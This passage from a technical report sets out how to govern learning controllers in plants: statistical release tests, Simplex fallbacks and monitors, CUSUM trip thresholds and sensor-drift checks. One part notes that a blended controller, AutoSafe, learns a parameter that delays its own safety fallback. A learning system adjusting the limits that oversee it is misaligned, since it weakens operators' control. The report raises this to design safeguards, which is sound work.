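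An auditor also cannot tell from a log whether a sensor was right. Two thermometers disagreed in Trane's trials, and nobody could tell from their readings which was wrong. Replay would reproduce the controller's decisions perfectly even from the faulty reading. A technician would have to check the thermometers against a reference thermometer. The contract should require a dated record of each calibration, with the sensor's readings before and after the adjustment. Without the earlier reading, nobody can estimate how far off the sensor was in existing log entries.

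## DEPLOY-RL: a deployment contract with a statistical guarantee

An action log lets an auditor reconstruct what a version of the controller did, but only after that version has run the plant. Someone must also decide beforehand whether a new version may take control. Jang, Baek and colleagues (*DEPLOY-RL*, 2026) propose a procedure for that decision and prove a limit on how often it approves an unsafe policy. They tested it on two simulated factories, with policies that stay frozen after training.

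### The contract

Their deployment contract covers only the decision to release a policy, so it could form one part of a governance contract. It has four items:

- A distribution of operating conditions, which gives the probability of each combination of sensor noise, delay, drift and other disturbances. Jang and colleagues mix 70 per cent ordinary conditions with 30 per cent stressed ones.
- A tolerated failure probability ε of 0.05. A policy counts as unsafe if it fails in more than 5 per cent of conditions drawn from the distribution.
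- A significance level α of 0.10, which limits the probability of deploying an unsafe policy.
- A fallback controller for cases where the evidence is too weak. In the experiments this is model predictive control that aims for limits 15 per cent tighter than the real ones.

The owner of the example plant would have to state how many hot afternoons, faulty thermometers and sudden load changes to expect, which few approval documents do. This mix matters as much as ε. A policy that never failed in ordinary conditions could fail in one in six stressed runs and still meet the contract, because 0.30 × 1/6 = 0.05. If the stressed conditions are also the dangerous ones, they should have their own ε.

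### What counts as a failure

Jang and colleagues give each simulated run a deployability score:

f = 1 − (0.5v + 0.3c + 0.2t/H)

Here v is the rate at which the policy broke its limits, c is the conditional value at risk (an average over the worst 5 per cent of outcomes), t is the time the plant took to recover and H is the length of the run. A run fails if its score, f, is below 0.8. Suppose the policy breaks a limit 10 per cent of the time in a 480-minute run, c is 0.3 and recovery takes 96 minutes. Then f is 1 − (0.05 + 0.09 + 0.04) = 0.82, so the run passes.

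The weights come from domain knowledge, and changing them by 20 per cent changed the headline error rate by only 1.2 points. But a weighted sum lets good results on one term offset bad results on another. If the other two terms were zero, a policy could break its limits 40 per cent of the time and still pass. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by counting a run as a failure if the policy misses its goal or exceeds its safety budget. A plant contract should do the same for hard limits and keep weighted scores for goals like comfort, where trade-offs are acceptable.

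### The search for the failure boundary

Most simulated conditions reveal little about a policy, because it either copes easily or fails badly. The informative conditions lie near the boundary where f = 0.8. To find them cheaply, Jang and colleagues fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the score in untested conditions and estimates its own uncertainty. They then run the simulator wherever this quantity is largest:

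a(x) = −|μ(x) − 0.8| + βσ(x) + γw(x)

Here μ is the predicted score, σ is its uncertainty, and w measures how common condition x is under the contract. DEPLOY-RL sets β to 2 and increases γ from 0.5 towards 2 during the search.

Suppose conditions A and B both have a σ of 0.05. A has a predicted score of 0.81 but is rare, with w = 0.2, while B has a predicted score of 0.85 and is common, with w = 1. Without the last term, A ranks higher, at 0.09 to 0.05, because it is closer to the boundary. With γ at 0.5, B ranks higher, at 0.55 to 0.19. The search therefore uses its runs on boundary conditions that the plant will actually meet.

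DEPLOY-RL needed 152 simulator runs per policy, compared with 185 for a similar search without the contract weighting and 280 to 320 for two other methods. That is 18 per cent fewer runs than the similar search. The often-quoted factor of two comes from the comparison with the two other methods.

A neural network trained on 200 other policies converts the search results into a predicted risk p̂ between 0 and 1. The raw failure count would be misleading because the search is designed to find failures.

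### Conformal calibration

The network's predictions may be wrong, so the method adds a safety margin. Conformal calibration sets such a margin by measuring how wrong the predictor was on earlier cases whose true answers are known. It works in four steps:

1. Train 500 calibration policies that the network has not seen. Jang and colleagues combined 18 training configurations with 28 random seeds.
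2. Run each one in at least 500 fresh conditions drawn from the contract. Set its label y to 1 if it fails in more than 5 per cent of them, and to 0 otherwise.
3. Give each policy an error score s = max(0, y − p̂), which is large when the network assigned a low risk to an unsafe policy.
4. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take number ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉ as the margin q. With n = 500 and α = 0.10, that is the 451st.

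The operator deploys a new policy if p̂ + q ≤ 0.05 and refuses it if p̂ > 0.05. Otherwise the operator abstains, and the fallback controller runs the plant.

If the new policy comes from the same source as the calibration policies, its error score is equally likely to take any of the 501 ranks, so the chance that it exceeds the 451st score is at most 50/501, just under 10 per cent. An unsafe policy is deployed only if p̂ ≤ 0.05 − q, which makes its error score at least 0.95 + q. That score is above the margin, so the chance that a new policy is both unsafe and deployed is at most 10 per cent.

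### Results on two simulated factories

One simulator was a proprietary model of a paper machine with 18 sensors and 3 actuators, where the policy had to hold the paper's weight within 2 per cent of target and its moisture within 1.5 per cent. The other was the Tennessee Eastman process, a public benchmark that simulates a chemical plant with 52 measured variables, 12 adjustable ones and 21 standard disturbances. False-go is the share of deployed policies that turned out to be unsafe, and coverage is the share of policies that received a definite yes or no.

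| Method | False-go | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DEPLOY-RL | 4.4% | 88.6% |
| Gate based on an ensemble of networks | 8.6% | 79.8% |
| Robust model predictive control | 11.2% | 71.4% |
| PID control | 22.3% | 94.1% |
| PPO, a standard learning method, with no gate | 29.4% | 97.2% |

The 4.4 per cent averages 3.7 on the paper machine and 5.1 on the chemical plant. It is about half the 8.6 per cent of the ensemble gate, the best baseline in the main comparison, but that comparison leaves out the search without contract weighting. When Jang and colleagues adjusted the methods to the same 85 per cent coverage, that search reached 7.2 per cent and DEPLOY-RL 4.8, which is a third lower.

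The row for robust model predictive control matters because the fallback is a controller of that kind. Jang and colleagues treat abstention as only a financial cost, but by their own measure this type of controller was unsafe more than twice as often as the policies DEPLOY-RL let through. The contract names a fallback without requiring anyone to test it. At the example plant, the old rules have years of operating records, which is better evidence, but the contract should still require the fallback to pass the same test.

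The results also depend on the contract describing the plant correctly. When actual conditions differed from the contract's by 10 per cent, the false-go rate rose to 7.2 per cent, and at 30 per cent it reached 19.4 per cent. Rolling recalibration, which repeats the calibration as conditions change, lowered the 19.4 per cent rate to 9.2 per cent, still twice the original rate. Jang and colleagues do not explain how a plant would measure the mismatch, so an operator could not easily tell which rate applied.

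### What the guarantee limits

The theorem limits the probability that a policy is both unsafe and deployed, which differs from false-go, the share of deployed policies that are unsafe. Suppose 100 policies come up for approval, the operator deploys 20, and 10 of those are unsafe. The joint probability is 10 per cent, so the guarantee holds, although half of the deployed policies are unsafe. The measured false-go of 4.4 per cent is encouraging for these two simulators, but the theorem does not guarantee it elsewhere.

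The contract's formal definition instead requires that the probability of deploying a policy that then fails in a randomly drawn condition be at most α. Even a safe policy may fail in 5 per cent of conditions, so the theorem only keeps this probability below about 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.145.

Under the scoring rule, a safe policy always scores 0, because y − p̂ cannot be positive when y is 0. An unsafe policy scores 1 − p̂. The effect of the margin therefore depends on how many of the 500 calibration policies are unsafe.

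With 49 or fewer, at least 451 scores are 0, so the 451st smallest is 0 and so is the margin. The rule becomes "deploy if p̂ ≤ 0.05", it never abstains, and calibration corrects nothing. The guarantee still holds, but only because unsafe policies are rare, and deploying every policy would satisfy it about as well.

With 50 or more unsafe policies, the margin is 1 minus the 50th-lowest predicted risk among them. If that risk is 0.60, the margin is 0.40 and no policy can be deployed, because p̂ + 0.40 always exceeds the 0.05 limit. Deployment is possible only if the 50th-lowest risk is at least 0.95. If it is 0.97, the margin is 0.03 and a policy needs p̂ ≤ 0.02.

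Jang and colleagues do not report the margins or the number of unsafe calibration policies. Their results include both deployments and abstentions (11.4 per cent of policies), which requires a margin between 0 and 0.05. If about 29 per cent of the calibration policies were unsafe, as with the ungated PPO policies, the network must have assigned a risk of 0.95 or more to roughly 100 of the approximately 147 unsafe ones. Such values make sense only if p̂ is the probability that a policy is unsafe, which is a different quantity from the tolerated failure rate of 5 per cent it is compared with.

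A small change would fix this. The error score could compare failure rates directly, as s = max(0, p̃ − p̂), where p̃ is the failure rate measured in step 2 and p̂ is the network's prediction of that rate. If the network underestimated the rate by no more than one percentage point for 90 per cent of calibration policies, the margin would be 0.01 and a policy would need a predicted failure rate of 4 per cent or less. The same proof would still hold, and the margin would grow gradually with the network's errors.

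The labels are also noisy. A policy with a true failure rate of 6 per cent is unsafe, but about one time in five it will fail in 25 or fewer of 500 test conditions and be labelled "safe".

### A simpler test of one policy

GS and colleagues run the policy under test in many independent simulated episodes, without the network or the calibration policies. They count the failures and compute the Clopper–Pearson upper bound, the highest failure rate that remains plausible given the count. A policy passes if that bound, at 90 per cent confidence, is at most 5 per cent. With no failures in N episodes, the condition is 0.95ᴺ ≤ 0.10, which requires at least 45 episodes.

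With 152 runs, as many as DEPLOY-RL uses for its search, a policy would pass with up to three failures. A policy with a true failure rate of 1 per cent would pass 93 per cent of the time, but one with a rate of 4 per cent, which the contract also allows, would pass only 14 per cent of the time. The test would need more runs to pass policies near the limit reliably. However, it gives a stronger guarantee than DEPLOY-RL, because at most 10 per cent of unsafe policies pass, whatever share of all policies is unsafe and however the other policies were trained. DEPLOY-RL's search is still useful for showing where a policy fails, which helps engineers draw the operating envelope.

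GS and colleagues used 10,000 runs for each setting. Two of twelve policies on three simulated robot tasks passed without noise. One policy failed 460 runs, a rate of 4.6 per cent, but did not pass because the upper bound on its failure rate was 5.1 per cent. They also tested nine combinations of sensor and actuator noise, dividing the allowed error among them so that the conclusions held for all nine together. For one of the two passing policies, 10 per cent noise on both sensors and actuators raised the failure rate from 2.9 to 68 per cent. Tests drawn from a contract distribution that omits such noise would not reveal this increase.

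### Why online adaptation breaks the proof

DEPLOY-RL's proof assumes that the new policy and the calibration policies are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change the probability of any observed result. Independent training runs from one set of recipes nearly meet this condition. Jang and colleagues list policy selection and non-stationary training as violations.

Daily retraining violates it in several ways. Version 143 of the example plant's controller learned from data that depended on the choices of versions 1 to 142. Version 200 has seen a summer that version 3 has not, so the two are not interchangeable. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* calls this kind of dependence on earlier data multistep feedback covariate shift. The 2024 paper allows inputs to depend on all earlier data but assumes that the relationship between inputs and results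 stays the same. A chiller that gradually fouls violates that assumption too.

Suppose engineers calibrate in spring, when 5 per cent of policies are unsafe, so the margin is 0. By August, 30 per cent of the daily refits are unsafe and the network misses half of them. The probability that a policy is both unsafe and deployed is now 15 per cent, above the promised 10, although the calculation was correct.

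One repair is to calibrate the learning procedure instead of single policies. Engineers could simulate 500 plants, each retraining daily by the same rule and applying the same approval test. Version 143 at the real plant would then be comparable with version 143 at each simulated plant, provided the simulation was accurate. However, with 152 search runs and 500 labelling runs per policy, a year of daily versions would take about 119 million simulated runs.

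*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a policy already known to be safe and limits how far a new policy may move away from it. It caps the ratio between the new policy's probability of choosing an action and the safe policy's. If the safe policy picks a setting 20 per cent of the time, a cap of 2 means the new one may pick it at most 40 per cent of the time. The method then reweights data from the safe policy by these ratios to find how high the cap can go before the estimated risk exceeds the tolerance.

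This suits an adaptive controller better because the theory accounts for how earlier policies affect later data. But it needs a safe policy that varies its actions, and the old rules at most plants do not vary theirs. Prinster and colleagues also assume a stationary environment. They tested the method on medical questions, active learning and the design of biological molecules, where the effects of a bad action do not carry over to the next one as they do in a chiller.

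Their guarantee also holds only on average. Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, point out that an average over many possible data sets may hide a high risk for a particular user's data set. Their version keeps the risk below the limit with a chosen probability at each round, though only approximately and as data accumulate. This second kind of guarantee is the useful one for a plant owner, who has only one plant.

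### Approving a new version every day

Even if exchangeability held, the example plant would make 365 release decisions a year, each with up to a 10 per cent chance of releasing an unsafe version. Expected counts add up whether or not the days are independent, so the guarantee allows up to 36.5 expected unsafe releases a year. An unsafe version is one that fails in more than 5 per cent of contract conditions, which need not mean an accident. At the measured false-go rate of 4.4 per cent, a plant that deployed every day would have about 16 unsafe releases a year.

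To hold the yearly expectation to 0.1, α has to fall to 0.1/365, or one in 3,650. Conformal calibration then needs far more policies, at least 1/α − 1, or 3,649, because the margin is score number ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉ in a sorted list of n scores, and that number can't exceed n. With the minimum number of policies, the margin is the largest score, so one unsafe calibration policy with a predicted risk below 0.95 would block every release. Tolerating nine such misses takes about 36,500 policies. The label noise, which Jang and colleagues consider small relative to an α of 0.10, would also be far too large for this smaller α.

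The direct test of GS and colleagues copes much better, because the number of runs grows only with the logarithm of 1/α.

| Releases a year | α for 0.1 expected bad releases | Calibration policies, at least | Failure-free runs per release in the direct test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 365 | 0.00027 | 3,649 | 160 |
| 52 | 0.0019 | 519 | 122 |
| 12 | 0.0083 | 119 | 94 |

Requiring no failures would reject many good versions. With 500 runs, the daily test could allow nine failures, and a version with a true failure rate of 1 per cent would pass on about 97 per cent of days. The example plant's controller may take up to a minute per decision, so 500 simulated days could need 2,400 machine-hours, or 100 machines running round the clock. Refitting every day but releasing once a week would need less computing. At that rate, the 500 policies that Jang and colleagues trained would almost be enough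 for their own method.

A plant can also spread its error allowance unevenly. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) studies programs that modify themselves and accept a change only after a test shows that it improves on the current version. One of its schedules gives attempt k an allowance of δ/[k(k + 1)], so the total never exceeds δ, however long the process runs. But on day 365, with δ = 0.1, the allowance is so small that conformal calibration would need 1.3 million policies. For a fixed number of releases, equal shares are simpler.

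Small allowances also block useful changes. In one calculation by Wu and colleagues, a modest real improvement passed 28.7 per cent of the time at an allowance of 0.05, but only 4.6 per cent of the time at the allowance for the tenth attempt. A daily refit seldom improves a controller by much, so a plant that required proof of improvement would rarely update. Requiring proof that the new version still meets the contract is more practical.

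That requirement permits slow decline. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated a policy that approved each update if it was not much worse than the last approved one. Performance steadily deteriorated, a problem they call bio-creep. Comparing each new version with every previously approved one controlled the problem. A fixed contract limit stops the decline at a failure rate of 5 per cent, but the example plant's rate could still rise from 1 to 4 per cent without any version failing the test. The change-control plan's limit on total change has to prevent that.

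Feng and colleagues limit the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window, because a fixed allowance for all time would eventually run out. In their simulations, the window covered 15 time steps and the limit was 0.2 bad approvals. With daily releases, that would permit about five a year.

### Simulator error

All these numbers describe the simulator. Jang and colleagues checked their paper-machine model against held-out production records, and they recommend repeating such checks and running a new policy in shadow mode, where it makes recommendations without controlling anything. But the theorem does not account for simulator error. If the simulator understates failure rates by three percentage points, a policy that fails 4 per cent of the time in simulation fails 7 per cent of the time on the plant, and more simulated runs would not reveal the difference.

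If engineers know the size of the gap, they can subtract it from the failure rate they are willing to accept. For a gap of three percentage points, they would test for a simulated failure rate of 2 per cent instead of 5, which raises the number of failure-free runs needed for daily releases from 160 to 407. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, note that this approach is valid only if the assumed gap is right, and that cautious guesses quickly make the result too loose to use.

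Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, measure the gap between simulation and reality with paired trials, in which a robot attempts the same task in both. If 37 of 40 paired trials succeed in simulation and 34 in reality, the simulator overstates the success rate by 7.5 percentage points in those trials. A 95 per cent success rate over thousands of further simulated trials then becomes an estimate of 87.5 per cent, with a confidence interval that allows for the small number of pairs. In their experiments, the method reduced the number of real trials needed by 20 to 25 per cent, though in one case the simulator was too inaccurate to help.

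Chen and Weng count only real outcomes as evidence. For each possible success rate, their software keeps an imaginary stake and bets against that rate before every real trial. It discards the rate when the stake grows twentyfold, which gives 95 per cent confidence. Simulators only determine the size of the bets, so a poor simulator widens the final interval but does not invalidate it. On average, their intervals were about half as wide as those of other methods, and with 30 trials or fewer they were about a third narrower.

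Both methods assume that the policy stays fixed during the real trials. If each trial is one day of plant operation, it takes 45 days without a failure to show from real data alone, with 90 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below 5 per cent. Simulation might shorten that to about a month. A plant that replaces its policy every night gets only one real trial per version, so approval of each version depends almost entirely on the simulator. Keeping each version for a month or more would let the owner check the simulator's predictions for that version against the plant before approving the next one.

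## A six-tonne robot and the setting of shutdown thresholds

A policy version that passes its release tests can still behave badly on the plant, so a governance contract also needs a way to take control from it while it is running. The contract's designers have to decide when to do so, what takes over, and when the learned policy may return.

### The Simplex architecture

The usual design goes back to a 2001 article by Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, and engineers call it Simplex. It combines a complex controller (here the learned one) with a simple fallback controller that engineers trust and a monitor that switches between them. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, use a version with compact mathematics. Let s be the list of the plant's deviations from its targets. The fallback's action is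 Fs, where F is a fixed matrix of gains, and the monitor computes a safety margin:

Δ(s) = 1 − sᵀPs

The matrix P comes from the proof that the fallback is stable. The margin is 1 when the plant is exactly on target and 0 at the edge of the region where the fallback can keep the plant. Control passes to the fallback when the margin falls to a chosen value, Δ_min, somewhat above 0.

Suppose the example plant's fallback can handle a water temperature up to 4 °C off target, or a flow up to 50 per cent off. If only the temperature is off, by x degrees, the margin is 1 − (x/4)², and with Δ_min at 0.3 the fallback takes over at 3.35 °C off target. If the flow is also 30 per cent low, the margin falls by a further 0.36 and the fallback takes over at 2.33 °C. Separate alarms on temperature and flow would miss this combination.

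The proof concerns only the fallback, so it still holds after a refit replaces the learned policy, which makes Simplex unusually well suited to online adaptation. Simplex does require that no action available to the learned policy can take the plant from Δ_min past 0 before the monitor's next check. Engineers can meet this condition by limiting how fast commands may change or by checking more often. The example plant's policy acts every five minutes, but its monitor could read the thermometers every ten seconds.

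### Switching back on a 6,000 kg robot

In its basic form, Simplex returns control to the learned policy as soon as the margin recovers, and the policy may then repeat its mistake. *Reversible Simplex Supervision with Post-Action Debt Accounting for Goal-Reaching RL* (Heydari Shahna, Kim and Mattila, 2026) addresses this problem using a 6,000 kg mobile robot that had to drive to a goal. The learned policy was a frozen lookup table that used the robot's distance to the goal, bearing, speed and rate of turn to select one of a fixed set of accelerations. Every 50 milliseconds the monitor chose between the learned policy and the fallback, and a faster loop adjusted the actuators 1,000 times a second. The fallback first braked and turned the robot towards the goal, then drove.

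The monitor uses a score, V, that reaches zero at the goal. After each learned action, it checks that V has dropped by at least a fixed amount, and by enough in proportion to the remaining errors in position and speed. It also checks that the robot is still in the region where the learned policy is allowed to run. If any check fails, the fallback takes over. By then the action has already happened and may have raised V, an increase that Heydari Shahna and colleagues call a debt.

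The learned policy gets control back only after a minimum time, in a permitted region, and once V has fallen from its value at takeover by more than a single action can raise it. If one action can raise V by at most 4 and the required drop is 6, a fallback that takes over at V = 50 has to bring it down to 44. The next bad action can raise V to at most 48, so every takeover starts at least 2 points lower than the one before. If V can never exceed 100, the robot arrives after at most 51 takeovers.

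In 24 trials on asphalt and soft ground, the fallback took over eight times, and the learned policy regained control under these rules every time. Eight successes are limited evidence, because a return that failed 31 per cent of the time would still succeed eight times in a row about one time in 20. The guarantee of arrival also assumes exact measurements and a proven limit on the debt. Heydari Shahna and colleagues did not establish either for the real robot, which estimated its position from cameras.

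In 20 matched simulations, the learned policy and the fallback each reached the goal every time when run alone. Switching between them with the repayment rule also succeeded all 20 times. Without the rule, 18 runs succeeded and two stopped because the monitor allowed neither controller to continue. This is weak evidence that the rule helps, because if it made no difference, both failures would still fall on that side about a quarter of the time. But the learned policy regained control about 40 times per run without the rule and 16 times with it. Two controllers that never failed alone failed in combination, so a contract should require tests of the combination. It should also specify what happens when the monitor allows neither controller, which on most plants the safety system would handle.

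The rule needs changes before a plant can use it. A chiller plant never reaches a goal that ends the run, and a hot afternoon would raise V whichever controller was running, so the limit on the number of takeovers no longer holds. The debt limit is also computed for one frozen policy. If the policy is retrained daily, engineers would have to compute the limit over every action the constraints permit, which gives a larger figure.

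The principle still applies to the example plant. If one bad action can warm the water by 0.5 °C, the fallback should cool it by more than that, measured from its temperature at takeover, before returning control to the learning controller. After the third takeover in a day, the fallback should keep control until an engineer has reviewed the log.

### Blending instead of switching

Hard switching can also stop a controller from learning. While the fallback is acting, the learned policy's requests do not affect the result, so the learner gets little information about how to avoid the next takeover. Cao and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated cart that balances a pole. The fallback steered the cart to the centre, while the learned policy had to hold it 0.1 or 0.2 metres to one side. Takeovers became less frequent at first, but after about 20,000 steps their rate levelled off and the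 learner's estimates of its own performance got much worse.

Their alternative, AutoSafe, mixes the two controllers' actions:

action = (1 − λ) × learned action + λ × fallback action

λ = (e^(p(1 − m)) − 1) / (e^p − 1)

Here m is the safety margin, rescaled to run from 1 in clearly safe conditions to 0 at the boundary, and p sets how late the fallback's influence grows. With p at 4, λ is 0.12 when half the margin is left and 0.66 when a tenth is left. If the policy requests water at 8 °C and the fallback requests 6 °C, the chiller receives 7.76 °C in the first case and 6.67 °C in the second. Random exploration is scaled by 1 − λ, so the controller experiments less as the margin shrinks and stops at the boundary, where the fallback has full control.

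AutoSafe broke no limits in any of four simulated tasks, over five runs each. Hard switching also broke none on two of the tasks, but on a simulated quadrotor it averaged 50 violations and learned almost nothing. On an insulin-dosing task, hard switching earned slightly more reward than AutoSafe, and on a four-legged robot the two methods' rewards overlapped widely. Cao and colleagues also trained AutoSafe three times on a real cart and pole. These results are good evidence that blending helps a learner, but a benchtop cart is very different from a process plant.

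Blending creates a governance problem because AutoSafe also learns p. When the cart's task conflicted more strongly with the fallback, p rose, so the fallback's influence began later. The learner is in effect adjusting its own trip threshold within a range the designers chose, so a contract should fix the upper end of that range and require re-certification to raise it. Blending also replaces takeovers, which staff can count, with a varying proportion, λ, so the action log needs to record λ at every decision.

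Software also cannot blend every command, because some of the example plant's 12 actions switch machines such as chillers on or off. Such a plant could blend its temperature setpoints and use ordinary Simplex for the rest.

Both designs build the fallback and the margin from a model of the plant, so a change in the plant can weaken them and also make the learner less safe. Coursey and colleagues found that the learning methods they tested broke safety limits more often just after the task changed, even though the limits had not. One of them, constrained policy optimization, limits expected violations at each update. Its violations jumped when a robot arm moved from closing a tap to pushing a button, and again when the button task came back. A method that penalised violations and protected old skills avoided the jump, but it completed 14 per cent of its tasks, against 85 per cent.

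After a known change, such as a new pump, it would make sense to raise Δ_min temporarily. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.5 on the example plant would trigger the takeover earlier, at 2.83 °C instead of 3.35 °C.

### How often a threshold trips by chance

The Simplex threshold comes from the physics of the plant. Many audit metrics, such as forecast error, have no physical limit, so engineers have to choose how unusual a value must be before control passes to the fallback. They usually measure this in standard deviations (σ).

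A common shutdown threshold is 3σ. If errors are independent and normally distributed, 0.27 per cent of them fall outside ±3σ. The example plant makes 105,120 decisions a year, so a healthy controller would trip about 284 times. Reducing that to one false trip a year requires a threshold of about 4.4σ, but a small lasting fault then becomes very hard to detect. If the average error shifts by 1σ, a reading exceeds the wider threshold about once in 3,300 decisions, or once every 11 days on average.

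A cumulative-sum alarm, or CUSUM, does better because it adds up evidence over time. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives the calculation for an upward shift:

C ← max(0, C + z − k)

At each decision, software adds the latest error z, in units of σ, to a running sum C and subtracts an allowance k. The alarm trips when C exceeds a limit h. In normal operation the allowance pulls C back towards zero. The best k is half the shift the alarm is meant to catch, so 0.5 suits a shift of 1σ. After such a shift, C grows by about 0.5 per decision. A second sum does the same for downward shifts.

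The statistics company SAS publishes tables of the average number of readings before an alarm. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, a healthy process gives a false alarm every 465 readings, and a 1σ shift sets off the alarm after 10.4. Those settings would not work on the example plant, where 465 decisions take less than two days. For longer intervals, Bourazas gives an approximation, which for k = 0.5 becomes:

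readings between false alarms ≈ 2(e^b − b − 1), with b = h + 1.166

The upward and downward sums can both trip falsely, so each may have only one false trip in two years, or 210,240 decisions. That gives an h of about 10.4. The table compares the rules on the example plant.

| Rule | False trips a year | Average time to detect a 0.5σ shift | 1σ shift | 3σ shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single reading beyond 3σ | 284 | 13 hours | 3.7 hours | 10 minutes |
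| Single reading beyond 4.4σ | 1 | 80 days | 11 days | 65 minutes |
| CUSUM, h = 5 | 226 | 3.2 hours | 52 minutes | 13 minutes |
| CUSUM, h = 10.4 | 1 | 11 hours | 1.8 hours | 24 minutes |

When each is set to allow one false trip a year, the CUSUM alarm detects a 1σ shift about 150 times faster than the 4.4σ single-reading limit. The single-reading limit is quicker for a sudden 6σ jump, which it usually catches at once. Bourazas notes that factories often run both kinds together. On the example plant, that would mean about two false trips a year.

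The false-trip count also grows with the number of metrics. The networks forecast 25 quantities, so one alarm on each would give about 25 false trips a year. Raising h to 13.6 brings the total back to about one, and the time to detect a 1σ shift rises only from 1.8 to 2.3 hours. A plant can therefore monitor many metrics with little delay in detection if it sets their limits together.

All these figures assume that errors are independent, which is rarely true in plants. The example plant makes a 15-minute forecast every five minutes, so consecutive forecasts cover much of the same period and tend to be wrong together. Bourazas shows that a correlation of 0.5 between successive readings cuts the interval between false alarms from 200 readings to 38. The standard remedy is to model the correlation and apply the alarm only to the part of each error that the previous errors do not predict. Real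 errors also include more extreme values than a normal distribution does. Before fixing h, engineers should run the alarm over a year of the action log and count the trips. A contract can specify the method by citing the international standard ISO 7870-4, which covers decision rules and run-length calculations, according to iTeh Standards' *Control charts*.

### What each audit metric misses

A sensible alarm rule is of little use on a metric that doesn't respond to the fault. These are the main candidates.

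| Audit metric | On the example plant | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constraint margin | the gap between each of the 24 limited measurements and its limit | harm that no limit covers, such as compressor wear |
| Override rate | the share of decisions in which the equipment received something other than the requested action | a policy that stays just inside limits that are too loose |
| Prediction error | measured minus forecast power and temperatures | a bad action with a correctly forecast result |
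| Distance from approved data | how far the 50 measurements lie from the nearest conditions in the approval records | a plant that responds differently under familiar readings, such as one with a fouled heat exchanger |
| Policy change on reference states | the difference between the new and the approved version's 12 settings on 500 stored conditions | a change in the plant, or in conditions outside the stored set |

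The override rate is the hardest to interpret because it falls both when the policy learns to respect the limits and when operators stop bothering to intervene. If the rate stops falling while the policy is still learning, as it did on the simulated cart, this suggests that the reward conflicts with the limits.

The plant should keep the networks from the last approval and compute the audit metric from their prediction errors. Networks that retrain every night learn the effects of a slow fault, so their errors stay small. Similarly, in parameter drift the error shrinks to zero while the estimate gets worse. The approved networks will be less accurate in a season they have no data on, so the approval records should cover a full year.

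If each of the 50 measurements independently left its normal range 1 per cent of the time, at least one would be outside its range at 39 per cent of decisions. The metric for distance from approved data therefore has to combine the measurements into a single value, and the alarm rule has to apply to that value.

Each search takes up to a minute, so comparing policies on 500 stored conditions takes at most about eight hours on one machine, and ten machines could finish well before a morning release. This comparison is the only metric in the table that can block a bad version before it controls anything. The stored conditions should include rare ones, such as a failed pump on a hot day, because a sample of ordinary days would contain hardly any.

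### A drifting sensor in a simulated sawmill

A faulty sensor can make all five metrics misleading, because software computes them from the same readings the policy uses. *Elektroniktidningen*, a Swedish electronics magazine, reported a test of this kind in which RISE, a Swedish research institute, had AI agents monitor a timber kiln in a simulated sawmill. The agents could diagnose faults and request actions within preset limits, but they were not reinforcement-learning controllers and did not learn a control policy from the kiln.

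During the test, a humidity sensor's readings gradually drifted from the true values. According to Elektroniktidningen, none of the AI models identified the fault, and no alarm went off even though the false readings led to damaged timber in the simulation. The magazine does not name the models or give the size of the drift, so the test is poor evidence of how well AI agents find faults in general. The test does illustrate how a plant can damage its product while its readings look plausible.

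Joakim Eriksson, who built the simulator, attributes an agent's usefulness to what its tools let it observe. RISE is now adding descriptions to the plant data that give each sensor's location, unit and reasonable values, since 50 °C is normal in a kiln and alarming in a cooling system. The work is part of a project that runs until April 2029, according to *Operational Technology for Reliable Interoperability*, a page from Vinnova, Sweden's innovation agency. The descriptions would help with readings that are implausible for the sensor's location. But a slowly drifting sensor can stay within its reasonable range for weeks, and catching it takes a second, independent measurement. In a kiln, staff could weigh a few sample boards, because timber loses weight as it dries.

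An energy balance can do the same job in a chiller plant. If 50 kilograms of water a second enter the chiller at 12 °C and leave at 6 °C, the chiller is removing 50 × 4.19 × 6 = 1,257 kW of heat. Its compressor adds about 250 kW, so the cooling towers should receive 1,507 kW, which can be checked with a separate flow meter and thermometers on the tower side. If the outlet thermometer reads 0.5 °C too high, the calculated heat removal drops to 1,152 kW, and the two sides differ by 105 kW. If that difference normally has a σ of 50 kW, a CUSUM alarm with h = 10.4 trips about 35 minutes after a sudden error of this size. A slow drift takes longer to detect, but the sum keeps growing for as long as the difference lasts.

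The check works only if the learner never trains on the imbalance and the tower-side sensors are calibrated separately. A technician who adjusts both sets of sensors against the same faulty reference would hide the error.

### Handing over a running plant

An emergency stop suits a machine that is safe when it stands still, such as a saw, but a continuous process can keep receiving material and heat after equipment stops. *Elektroniktidningen* notes that slowing or stopping one machine can also affect other parts of production. If the example plant's trip switched off the chillers, the building would keep warming, and a plant that allows each chiller only one start and stop every two hours could not restart them quickly. The trip should therefore transfer control and leave the equipment running, while the safety system keeps its separate authority to shut equipment down.

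The trip threshold has to leave time for the fallback to act. The rule suggested earlier for the example plant trips when the water has been more than 2 °C above its setpoint for three decisions in a row. Up to 15 minutes can pass between the moment the water crosses 2 °C and the third high reading. If the water warms by 0.1 °C a minute after a failure, it could by then be as much as 3.5 °C above the setpoint. If the fallback then needs 15 minutes to bring another chiller into service, the water could reach 5 °C above the setpoint. The rule is safe only if the building can tolerate that. Otherwise the plant needs a lower threshold or more frequent checks.

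Switching from the learned policy to the fallback controller can itself upset the plant. If the fallback is a PID loop, its accumulated-error term may be weeks out of date when it takes over. Suppose the learned policy is running a pump at 70 per cent and the fallback's proportional term is 10. If its accumulated term is still 40 from its last use, the pump drops at once to 50 per cent. Engineers avoid this with bumpless transfer, which sets the accumulated term to 60 at the moment of the switch so that the output starts at 70 and moves smoothly from there. For machines that are only on or off, such as chillers, the fallback should take over with the same machines running and then change them one at a time.

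### Testing a fallback that rarely runs

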